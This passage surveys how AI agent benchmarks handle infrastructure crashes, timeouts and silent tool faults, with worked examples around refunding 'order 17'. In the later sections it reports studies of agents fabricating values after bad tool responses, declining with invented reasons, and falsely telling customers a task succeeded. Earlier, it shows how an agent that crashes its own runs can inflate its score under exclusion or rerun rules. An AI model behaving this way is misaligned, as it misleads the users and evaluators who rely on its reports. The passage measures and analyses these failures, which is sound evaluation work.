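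The scores alone don't prove this. The score would have risen by 3.7 points if all the rescued runs had passed, and not at all if none had. The rise of about 2 points is consistent with half of them passing but, given the noise, also with hardly any passing. Anthropic says it observed the pattern in its data, which is better evidence than the total scores.

Beyond 3×, the extra resources did more than prevent crashes. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer hit an error had passed, more than 2 points of the gain must have had another cause. Anthropic attributes that remainder to approaches that need generous resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

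These crashes are hard to classify, as one task that requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, shows. Some models first install a large collection of data-science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The crash therefore results from both the limit and the agent's choice to install the packages. It is an infrastructure failure if the limit is an accident of the evaluator's setup, but the agent's failure if working within the limit is part of the task.

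The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount and a higher kill limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of 3× met this condition. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings.

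### One set of 100 runs, several scores

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on a set of shop tasks. It passes 60 and fails 30, and the other 10 crash. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the crashed runs.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Assumption about the 10 crashed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60/100 | 60% | none would have passed |
| Exclude them | 60/90 | 66.7% | they would have passed as often as the others |
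| Rerun them, and 2 pass | 62/100 | 62% | the reruns show what the originals would have done |
| Rerun them, and 8 pass | 68/100 | 68% | the same |

Without crashes, the score would have been between 60% and 70%. Counting crashes as failures always gives the lowest score in this range. That score is about right if Anthropic's explanation holds and most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, but it is too low if an outage hit runs at random.

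Excluding crashed runs works well for random outages, but it gives too high a score if crashes cluster on hard tasks. Suppose the 100 runs divide like this:

| Tasks | Pass | Fail | Crash | Pass rate of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50 runs) | 45 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| Hard (50 runs) | 15 | 25 | 10 | 37.5% |

If the 10 crashed runs had passed at the same rate as the other runs on hard tasks, they would have added 3.75 passes on average, for a score of 63.75%. Excluding them gives 66.7% because it keeps all 50 easy runs but only 40 hard ones. If the crashes had clustered on easy tasks, excluding them would have made the score too low.

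Longer runs are also more likely to be interrupted. If each step has a 0.2% chance of hitting an outage, about 98% of 10-step runs finish without one, but only 67% of 200-step runs do. An evaluator who discards interrupted runs therefore loses about a third of the 200-step runs.

The bias can be extreme when the agent causes the crash. An agent might pass 60 of 100 runs and get stuck in the other 40, each time starting so many processes that the host kills its container. Excluding the crashed runs gives it a score of 60/60, or 100%, while an agent that got stuck equally often but exited normally would score 60%.

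Rerunning solves the problem of the task mix, because every task keeps its place in the average. In the example with easy and hard tasks, it would give 63.75% on average. But it doesn't remove the advantage of an agent that causes its own crashes. If an attempt at a task passes with probability p and crashes with probability k, and the evaluator reruns it until it finishes, the chance of a pass is:

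```
p + k·p + k²·p + … = p / (1 − k)
```

For a single task, rerunning crashed attempts until one finishes is the same as excluding the crashes. Suppose an agent chooses a resource-heavy approach, which always crashes, half the time and a lighter one, which always works, the rest of the time. After enough reruns it scores 100%, although it succeeds on only half of its first attempts.

UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, warns that retrying crashed samples can bias results. If a bug makes the agent crash only on certain kinds of input, those inputs get retried more often and may have a higher chance of success. *Handling Errors* recommends checking afterwards whether the retried samples have significantly different results from the others. Inspect can also leave crashed samples unscored, or score whatever state the agent had reached,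 so the evaluator has to choose how to handle them.

The timing and cause of the errors can show how much bias to expect. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences the behaviour of language models, about 6% of samples failed. More than 95% of these failures came from external infrastructure. For a short period every new run failed, and then the failures stopped. Most of the failed runs therefore probably ended before the model wrote anything, so its behaviour couldn't have affected whether they failed. Failures that occur late in a run, or mainly after one kind of action, would be more worrying.

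Scoring an infrastructure failure as the agent's failure can affect what the agent learns in training. Suppose GRPO compares eight runs of a task, all of which would have succeeded, but an outage stops one and the software scores it as zero. Training then discourages whatever that run did before the outage, even if every step was correct.

### Timeouts and the missing quarter

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a repaired version, 2.1. To analyze why agents fail, they kept only passes, completed runs with a wrong result, and runs in which the agent ran out of time. They excluded the roughly 27% of the original runs that had other infrastructure errors, such as authentication errors and sandbox crashes.

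Removing 27% of the runs leaves a lot of room for bias. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining runs, its pass rate over all runs could have been anywhere from about 44% to 71%, depending on how the missing runs would have ended. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, since many of these errors can occur before the agent has done anything, but the filtered results can't show how much smaller.

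Buchanan and colleagues kept the timed-out runs because an agent that times out can still leave the correct state. Of the timed-out runs that the tests graded, 11.8% passed. An agent working on order 17 might issue the refund and update the status, then run out of time while writing to the customer. A state check correctly accepts this run, but a rule that failed every timeout would reject it.

Timeouts accounted for more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The share varied with the program that connected the model to its tools, from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. When Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original, many apparent differences in ability shrank. Under the original limit, the program Codex scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2 with GPT 5.4 and 30 points higher with GPT 5.4 mini. The longer limit closed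 most of the first gap and cut the second to 5 points, because Terminus-2 had mostly been slower rather than less capable.

A slow agent that misses a reasonable deadline has failed the task as set, but a limit is unreasonable if even a correct solution barely fits. Buchanan and colleagues found tasks where the reference solution, the tests or the agents' attempts reached the memory or disk limit. Where resources had caused failures, they required new limits of at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed, or as close as possible to the original proposal for the task.

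The environment can be at fault even when it has enough memory. The company Z.ai repaired the environments of all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example by installing a package whose absence crashed the agent. It reported that these repairs alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%.

A broken environment can also make a score too high. In one task, a faulty build left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, and they accepted results that the repaired tests reject. The task's average pass rate fell from 53.3% in version 2.0 to 36.7% in version 2.1.

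Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, applied Anthropic's method to the whole benchmark. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and answers that exceed the maximum output length. These reflect the agent's own behaviour more than a killed container does, but the settings still matter. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the output limit. The maintainers say that enabling a setting that allows longer answers might have helped.

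They also changed the version numbers to show how a revision affects old results. The first number increases when the agent's resources change, so evaluators have to run the agents again. The second increases when the grader changes, so they only have to regrade the saved runs.

### When does the agent become responsible?

InfraBench and TerminalWorld both divide failures by when they happen. InfraBench (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents full administrative rights to repair broken computer systems, such as a storage cluster or a job scheduler. If the environment fails before the agent starts, InfraBench retries the attempt without scoring it. Once the agent can act, InfraBench scores every attempt. It checks the final state even after a timeout or an abnormal exit, and counts any damage the agent causes against the agent. If the system is so damaged that the grader can't run, the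 attempt is labeled "uncovered" and scores zero.

Gao and colleagues explain that an agent therefore "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". This matters in their benchmark because a careless repair can easily cut off another machine. In one task, some agents repaired the trust records that had blocked access to data, but made another server unreachable. The drawback of the rule is that an agent also loses points if the testbed or the model provider fails halfway through for unrelated reasons.

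In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 command-line tasks based on recordings of real developers. They classified a run as an error only if the evaluation software failed before the agent could attempt the task, and they counted agent timeouts as failures. They reported two pass rates for each agent, one over all tasks and one excluding errors.

| Agent software | Model | Errors | Pass rate, all tasks | Pass rate without errors |
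|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.5% | 45.0% | 57.3% |
| Terminus-2 | GPT-5.5 | 5.5% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 | 13.5% | 48.5% | 56.1% |

With Claude Opus 4.7, Terminus-2 leads OpenHands by 17.5 points on all tasks but by only 7.5 points when the errors are excluded. With GPT-5.5, Terminus-2's lead over Codex CLI shrinks from 5 points to half a point. The main reason is that the evaluation software has to install OpenHands and Codex CLI inside each container, which fails on old operating systems whose package servers no longer work. Terminus-2 doesn't need to be installed there.

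The right pass rate depends on the purpose. The lower figure suits someone who wants to use an agent on a ten-year-old server, because it counts the agent's failure to install there. The higher figure is better for comparing how well agents solve problems, but it covers different tasks for different agents. It leaves out 43 tasks for OpenHands and 7 for Terminus-2 with the same model. If tasks on old systems are unusually hard, leaving them out makes OpenHands look better than it is. For one comparison between models, Chu and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the 179 tasks on which none of the eight models had an error.

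An evaluator can also divide failures by cause. *From Evidence to Action* leaves runs unscored if infrastructure failed, at whatever point this happened, but counts invalid tool calls and budgets that the agent used up as failures. Applied to order 17, the three rules would give these results:

| What happens | InfraBench | TerminalWorld | Rule based on cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The container never starts | retry without a score | error, reported separately | no score |
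| The model provider goes down after the lookup | fail | fail | no score |
| The agent disables its own network connection before the refund | fail | fail | fail |

The rule based on cause gives the fairest result in the second row, but someone has to identify the cause correctly. This is easy for a provider outage, because the log contains the provider's error and other runs fail at the same time. It can be hard when a container runs out of memory, as the statistical task in Anthropic's experiment shows. Running the reference solution under the same limits helps, because if it also crashes, the agent's choices can't be the whole explanation. A rule based on time doesn't require this investigation and leaves less room for an evaluator to excuse a favourite agent.

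### Rerunning without creating new errors

A rerun has to start from a clean state. Suppose the provider fails just after the agent has issued the refund for order 17. If the evaluator restarts the agent on the same database, a careless agent will refund the customer again, while a careful one will find the existing refund and face a different task from the original. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) therefore reruns such cases on a clean account and records each rerun beside the original, which no longer counts. *From Evidence to Action* allows a limited number of automatic retries after connection errors, but never retries an action that has consequences.

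The evaluator also has to choose the rule before seeing the results, since that choice determines whether the 100 runs above yield 60% or 66.7%. *ETA* (2026), which tests agents on embodied tasks, requires evaluators to fix the exclusion rules and the denominator in advance. When it compares two versions of an agent on the same task and an infrastructure failure may have affected one of them, it discards both runs. Otherwise one version's score could exclude its hardest tasks while the other's included them. Running out of time or tool calls in a working environment still counts as a failure.

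Evaluators should report the runs they exclude. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving infrastructure errors a separate verdict that neither passes nor fails the agent, but still counting them. If crashes keep removing runs, the remaining ones no longer represent the intended sample. *From Evidence to Action* reports that 2,062 of the 2,073 planned runs (99.5%) in its full set of additional experiments received a score. Even if all 11 missing runs had ended the same way, they could have changed an overall pass rate by only about half a percentage point.

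Some measurements are missing because of the agent's own behavior. In *Trust and Task Completion*, certain email tasks present a hazard only after the agent writes to someone. If the agent never writes, the run doesn't show whether it would have handled the hazard safely. The evaluators don't rerun the task, because the environment worked. They count the task as not completed and leave the safety result blank.

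## Tools that return wrong data without an error

A tool that returns wrong data may not leave an error message for an evaluator to find later, as a killed container or a provider outage usually does. Suppose the agent looks up order 17 and the tool returns a total of $52 instead of $40, in the usual format and with the status "ok". The agent then refunds $52, so the customer receives $12 too much even though every program finished normally.

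*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of failure. In a *signalled failure*, the tool's response marks the call as failed, for example with the status "error" and a server error code. A timeout also counts as signalled, even when it is unclear whether a write took effect. In an *unsignalled failure*, the response has a status that normally means success, but its content is missing, damaged or wrong. Some unsignalled failures are easy to recognise, such as a total that reads "[REDACTED]". The $52 is harder to catch because nothing in the response looks unusual.

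### From the wrong data to the verdict

The effect on the verdict depends on where the wrong data ends up.

| What happens | Final state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup returns $52 for order 17, and the agent refunds $52 | one refund of $52 | pass if the check tests only that a refund exists, fail if it tests the amount |
| The customer asks only for their store-credit balance, which is $40. The lookup returns $52, and the agent reports $52 | unchanged | pass |
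| `create_refund` returns a confirmation but writes no record | no refund | fail |
| `create_refund` wrongly deducts a $5 fee, and the designer used the same tool to build the reference state | one refund of $35 | pass |

When the agent writes the wrong amount, a check on the amount field correctly rejects the run, but the agent may not be at fault. A careful agent could have noticed the error if the customer had mentioned $40 or the items in the order added up to $40, but not if every available source gave $52.

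A state check that doesn't test the value a tool got wrong will miss the error. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) injected faults into ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool tasks. In 27 of 122 traceable runs without the paper's monitor, a corrupted value reached a later tool call or the final answer, and ToolMaze still counted 17 of those 27 runs as successes. ToolMaze scores the recorded run rather than a database, so this result shows the same kind of mistake but doesn't directly measure state checks.

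Answering the question about store credit requires no change to the database, so the diff is empty whether the agent reports $40, $52 or nothing. A required-output test like τ-bench's would catch the wrong balance, as long as the designer took the expected answer from the database and not from the faulty lookup.

When a tool falsely confirms a refund, the state check correctly finds that the customer has not received it, but unfairly fails an agent that had no reason to doubt the tool. A partial write is similar, except that the tool makes some of the change. The agent could catch the false confirmation by checking the refunds table, as it could after a timeout. But if the tool never writes anything, the state check fails even an agent that investigates and reports the problem.

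A faulty reference state is the hardest case to discover because every verdict looks normal. It can arise in pipelines such as StateForge, which run a reference solution to produce the target state. If the tool records $35 when the solution requests a $40 refund, it does the same for the agent, so the two states match and the agent passes. An agent that noticed the shortfall and refunded another $5 would fail. A handwritten assertion that the refund is $40 would fail every ordinary run, which would probably lead the designer to the bug.

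### Silent faults in real tools

Such faults also occur outside experiments. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection that connects AI agents to scientific databases, in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*. Calls pass through a wrapper, which translates between the agent and the database's programming interface (API). Singh and colleagues call a failure silent if the call appears to succeed, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and neither the agent nor the user is told about the limitation.

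The auditors had a coding agent compare documentation, websites and interfaces to find likely discrepancies. They turned these into test cases and ran them through an agent. Two auditors then checked 198 cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' APIs and 25 in the wrappers. The most common problem was missing data or fields, occurring 38 times.

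One search of EMDB, a database of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of its more than 61,000 records. The wrapper for ClinVar, which collects reports on human genetic variants, drops the field that shows whether a report contributed to a variant's overall classification. The agent usually told the user about explicit errors, such as a failed login, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete.

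A similar limit could affect order 17. If the shop's refund list stops after 1,000 records and yesterday's refund is number 1,001, the agent concludes that nobody has refunded the order and pays the customer again.

The auditors wrote tests for faults they already suspected, so the 46% failure rate (91 failures) depends mainly on how often their suspicions were right. It doesn't measure how often calls to these databases go wrong.

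Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent 15 public research APIs requests containing plausible mistakes. Ten ignored at least one misspelled or misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered query. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one silent failure when other faults are included, such as pages that the service cut short without a warning. In these cases, the original mistake comes from the agent or its documentation, but the service hides it by accepting the request.

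### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents react to the two kinds of failure. It used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, whose simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel services keep a state. Six models, including three reasoning models, made 1,920 runs. Software added for the experiment injected at most one fault into each run, and calls after the fault worked normally.

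Three of the faults return an explicit error: a timeout, an unavailable tool, or a rejected parameter name. The fourth returns a wrong value in the correct format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing. The environment's real state is still what a successful call would have produced.

A language model then labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on the tool's response and the agent's next message. The model was not told whether the run contained a fault. Its labels matched a human's on 86% of the 92 runs that the human also labeled.

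| Tool response | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Declared error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Well-formed wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Successful call, no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row matters for interpreting the others. Since agents reported problems in about a quarter of the runs without a fault, some of the 58.8% may also have had nothing to do with the wrong value. If these unrelated reports were equally common in every condition, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in about 44% of the remaining runs:

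```
(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%
```

The same calculation gives 88% for declared errors. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error channel and not to the content of a response.

The wrong values barely affected the final states. Kraishan compared the final state of each run that received a wrong value with the state the same model had reached on the same task without a fault. The two matched exactly 60.4% of the time. Even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because models don't behave identically on every attempt, and the gap between the two rates is within ordinary variation. An agent that only reads a wrong value and passes it on changes its report to the user but not the environment, as with the store-credit balance.

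A general instruction didn't help. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 59.6% of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

### What agents tell the user

Sethi and colleagues studied what agents do after receiving an unusable response. Their benchmark has 1,024 questions about data in fictional internal systems, such as a bank account's balance or a product's stock. The software forces the model to call the right tool, and every call returns the same unusable response, so the model can't find the answer by trying again. The honest answer is to report that the retrieval failed. Sethi and colleagues count the model as dishonest if it states a value that the tool's response doesn't support, or if it declines to answer for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent privacy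 policy.

The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses 10.2% of the time. The rate was 14.1% with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a widely used framework for building agents. The type of failure mattered more than the prompt. These are the rates for the prompt with the 14.1% average:

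| Tool response | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired information | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Declared server error or timeout | 0.0% |

Sethi and colleagues' remedy is a short added paragraph, though they describe it as one sentence. It requires the model to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval succeeded or failed, and it lists the signs of failure. This reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to verify the response, without requiring a status line, left the rate at 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering.

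The benchmark contains only failures, so these rates don't measure how often the new instruction would make a model reject a good result. An agent that always reported a failed retrieval would get a perfect score. The listed signs, such as an empty result or unreadable text, also wouldn't help an agent detect a wrong but plausible total of $52.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents more room to recover. Their 30 multi-step tasks use real files, databases and a local web server, and each has an alternative route to the correct answer. Four models made 2,100 runs with one of nine types of fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the known truth and chose one of three outcomes:

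| Outcome | Share of runs with a fault |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% |
| Honest failure (no result, or a report that the data is unavailable) | 37.1% |
| Confident fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) | 17.3% |

Fabrication rates ranged from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. Partial data caused the most fabrication, at 38.3%. In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The 38.3% is probably too low, because the fault had nothing to remove, and so changed nothing, in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

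Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the tool's response caused the fabrication by changing only the response and keeping the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

Kaynar and colleagues use the term *silent ingestion* for the mechanism by which an agent immediately accepts faulty data and builds its answer on it. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. An instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. When nothing indicates that a table is incomplete, the agent has no basis for applying the instruction.

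### Why the rates differ

The three experiments measure different things, so their headline rates don't belong on one scale.

| | Kraishan | Sethi and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | no visible reaction to a wrong value | an unsupported value, or a false reason for declining | a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact |
| Rate | 41% | 10–25%, depending on the prompt | 6–26%, depending on the model |
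| Faults included in the rate | one unsignalled type | six unsignalled and two signalled types | two unsignalled and seven signalled types |
| Can the agent still get the right answer? | yes, because later calls work | no | yes, by another route |
| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in two versions | mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash | two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |

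The mix of faults in a benchmark can change a rate considerably. The 14.1% average in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark weights eight fault types equally, and the rate for each of the two signalled types is 0%. Leaving those two out raises the average to 18.8% without any change in the model's behaviour.

Whether an answer counts as dishonest also depends on the definition used. Suppose an agent says it isn't allowed to look up account balances when the tool actually returned an empty result. Sethi and colleagues count this as dishonest, but under Kaynar and colleagues' rules it is an honest failure because the agent states no value. If an agent receives half a table and adds it up correctly, "fabrication" is a strong word for the result. Neither experiment shows that the agents meant to deceive anyone.

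The results on reasoning also seem to conflict. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yet Kraishan's reasoning models reacted to faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. This may be because Kraishan's judge was given only what the agent wrote next, so a model that detected a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. Kraishan also compared separately trained models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning.

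Most of these models are now old, but newer ones still struggle when nothing in the tool's response hints that the data is wrong. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count records in a catalogue that ignored or misapplied part of the query and returned only a number. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol reported a wrong count in 59%, 62% and 89% of these runs.

### Outcome Monitors, step by step

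An Outcome Monitor, the method that Panthi and Abdelfattah propose, compares each tool response with patterns from earlier runs. It works in five steps:

1. The software collects tool responses from clean runs on other tasks.
2. It looks for patterns that held in every one of these responses and stores them as *contracts*.
3. During a new run, it compares each tool response with the tool's contracts. If the response satisfies them all, it goes to the agent unchanged.
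4. If the response violates a contract, the software still delivers it, but attaches a note. The note names the suspicious field, gives the expected and observed values, and lists available tools that might provide the same information.
5. The agent decides whether to try one of these tools, repeat the call or ignore the note.

The software requires a minimum amount of evidence before it accepts a pattern. For the shop, the contracts might look like this:

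| Type of contract | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated argument | a lookup of order 17 returns order number 17 | 2 responses |
| Positive value | the total is above zero | 3 responses |
| Known category | the status is one that appeared in clean runs | 4 responses with at most 8 different values |
| Linear relation | the amount charged equals the total | 4 responses with at least 3 different values |
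| Date order | the delivery date isn't before the order date | 2 responses |

Some contracts check for missing fields and wrong data types. Others check a linear relation g = αf + β between two numeric fields, f and g, in the same response. With α = 1 and β = 0, the fields must be equal. If the lookup returns a total of $52 but a charge of $40, it violates this contract and the agent gets a warning. If both fields contain $52, every contract holds and the agent gets no warning, even if the correct amount is different.

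*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark with tool faults that are either explicit or implicit and either temporary or permanent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks without faults but only 6% when a tool kept returning plausible wrong data. A prompt that warned about tool failures raised the 6% to 25%.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on 80 of the harder tasks with implicit faults, giving the warning prompt to agents both with and without the monitor. Across four models, the monitor raised the number of completed runs from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9% to 28.1%). In 62 pairs of runs, the agent failed without the monitor and succeeded with it, while in 7 pairs the opposite happened.

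In τ-bench's retail tasks, the monitor's benefit depended on the fault. When the lookup returned an order status that doesn't exist, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without the monitor and 20 with it. When the payments no longer matched the price of the items, it completed 35 either way. Most runs with that second fault succeeded even without the monitor, so there were fewer failures for it to prevent.

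The list of alternative tools accounts for most of the measured gain. In a separate test, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every tool response. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with a warning alone, and 43 with a warning and the list. A warning apparently helps little unless the agent also knows what to try next. A benchmark run with the monitor therefore measures how well an agent performs when it receives hints about how to recover.

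### Faults outside the learned contracts

The main tests used types of fault that contracts can describe. For a harder test, Panthi and Abdelfattah had an author who hadn't seen the contracts write eight new types of fault, based on a published list of real incidents. The monitor detected about 46% of them. On the Flash model, it detected 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of 27 that changed the content of plausible text. It missed all eight responses that had been cut short. The monitor didn't increase the number of completed tasks.

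The method's limits were clearer when Dip and colleagues tested it on their wrong counts. The contracts were violated in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one, so a warning did not indicate a fault. A wrong count can satisfy the contracts because a value such as 500 has the right type and is positive even when it is incorrect. Agents gave wrong answers in 72.2% of the faulty runs with the monitor and 74.0% without it.

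Detecting such a fault takes another query. Suppose the shop has 500 refunds, none of them for order 17, and the service ignores the order filter. The agent asks how many refunds order 17 has and gets 500. Dip and colleagues' software, SilentGuard, would then test this identity:

```
N(order 17) + N(not order 17) = N(all refunds)
```

A service that ignores the filter returns 500 for all three queries. Two of the counts should add up to the third, and 500 + 500 isn't 500, so the software detects that the results are wrong.

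Warning agents that the test had failed had little effect, and 70.1% of answers across seven open-weight models were still wrong. SilentGuard therefore withholds the number and stops the agent from reporting a count that hasn't passed the test. This reduced wrong answers to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because agents nearly always replied that they couldn't determine the count. With six types of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the method, 24.5% of answers were still wrong. Some of these faults satisfied the identity, just as a wrong total would if it were stored consistently throughout the shop's records.

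### Scoring a run with a faulty tool

An agent gets no credit for correctly reporting that "the count cannot be determined" if the check requires a number, or for reporting that the refund tool is broken if the check requires a refund. This is fair only if the agent could have done better.

*ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested whether the original answer could still be recovered after evaluators removed evidence from a tool's response. A human annotator could at least partly recover it in all the lightly damaged cases but in only 35% of the heavily damaged ones. A benchmark that keeps the original answer as its reference counts the remaining 65% as agent failures, although the response no longer contained enough information to recover that answer.

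ToolMaze defines success differently depending on the fault. If a tool has failed permanently and the task offers no alternative, the agent succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem. If `create_refund` never wrote anything, refunding order 17 would become a no-change task. The check should then accept an unchanged database, but only with evidence that the agent tried the tool and told the customer the truth about the result.

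Evaluators can apply such a rule only if they know the tool was at fault. In an experiment with injected faults, the software can log both the real response and the altered one, as Panthi and Abdelfattah's software does. In an ordinary benchmark, the snapshots can provide some of the same evidence. If the database held a total of $40 throughout the run and the lookup returned $52, the lookup was wrong, and the evaluator can record a tool fault instead of an agent failure.

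This comparison can't reveal a write tool that stores the wrong amount, because the database then holds only the wrong amount. The designer has to work out the expected value without using the tool. Dip and colleagues did this by computing every correct count directly from the data they loaded into the catalogue. For the shop, the designer could call `create_refund` once with $40 before the benchmark starts and read the new record directly from the table.

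## When the agent's report and the final state disagree

A faulty tool can lead an agent to tell a customer something untrue, but agents also give false reports when every tool works. For example, an agent may tell a customer that it has refunded order 17 without having called `create_refund`. A state check doesn't take the agent's messages into account, so it can fail a run that the agent reported as a success or pass one that the agent reported as a failure.

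| | State check passes | State check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | The refund exists, and the agent tells the customer so | The agent tells the customer that the $40 is on its way, but the refunds table has no record |
| Agent doesn't report success | The refund exists, but the call timed out and the agent tells the customer that it failed | The agent says it couldn't issue the refund, and there is none |

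A *false success* is a run in which the agent reports completion but the state check finds that the task was not done. It can do more harm than an admitted failure, because a customer who expects the money has no reason to ask again. Such reports are common after duplicate writes. In Limbo, agents reported completion in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate write.

### 616 false successes

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The runs cover eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The last three columns give shares of the failed runs.

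| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% (616 runs) | 44% (753 runs) | 21% (361 runs) |

The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs. Their share of a model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A high share doesn't necessarily mean many false reports. An agent that fails 10 runs out of 100 and reports 8 of those failures as successes has a share of 80%. One that fails 40 and misreports 12 has a share of 30%, but it misleads more customers.

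The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it acts, which could have helped it catch its mistakes. But when Advani read the reasoning in its false successes, the model had argued that the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Telecom differs from the other domains because the simulated customer can also act on the phone and see whether it works. Advani suggests that this second source of information reduces false success, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 cases. The labelling method may also contribute to the low share of false successes, because it searches for phrases that suit refunds and bookings and would count a message such as "your connection is working again" as unclear. Still, if every unclear telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the share in either of the other domains.

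### How the wording decides the label

The labels come from searching the agent's closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set indicates a claim of completion and includes "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second indicates an admission, a question or a handover, such as "I cannot", "shall I proceed" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if the message matches only the first set, and as an honest failure if it matches only the second. Messages that match both sets or neither are labelled unclear.

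To validate the labels, Advani had annotators read 200 failed runs, half from each labelled class, and classify them before seeing the automatic label. Their labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of cases, with a Cohen's κ of 0.86, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 matched the human labels in 83.5% of cases. The sample left out the unclear runs, so it doesn't show how many false successes the phrases missed.

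A true report can also be labelled a false success. Suppose the agent creates the correct refund for order 17, doesn't update the status, and writes "Your refund of $40 has been processed." The customer has the money, but the run fails and the message contains "has been", so it gets that label. The annotators classified the agent's closing behaviour and didn't look for the record that made the check fail, so their agreement doesn't rule out such cases.

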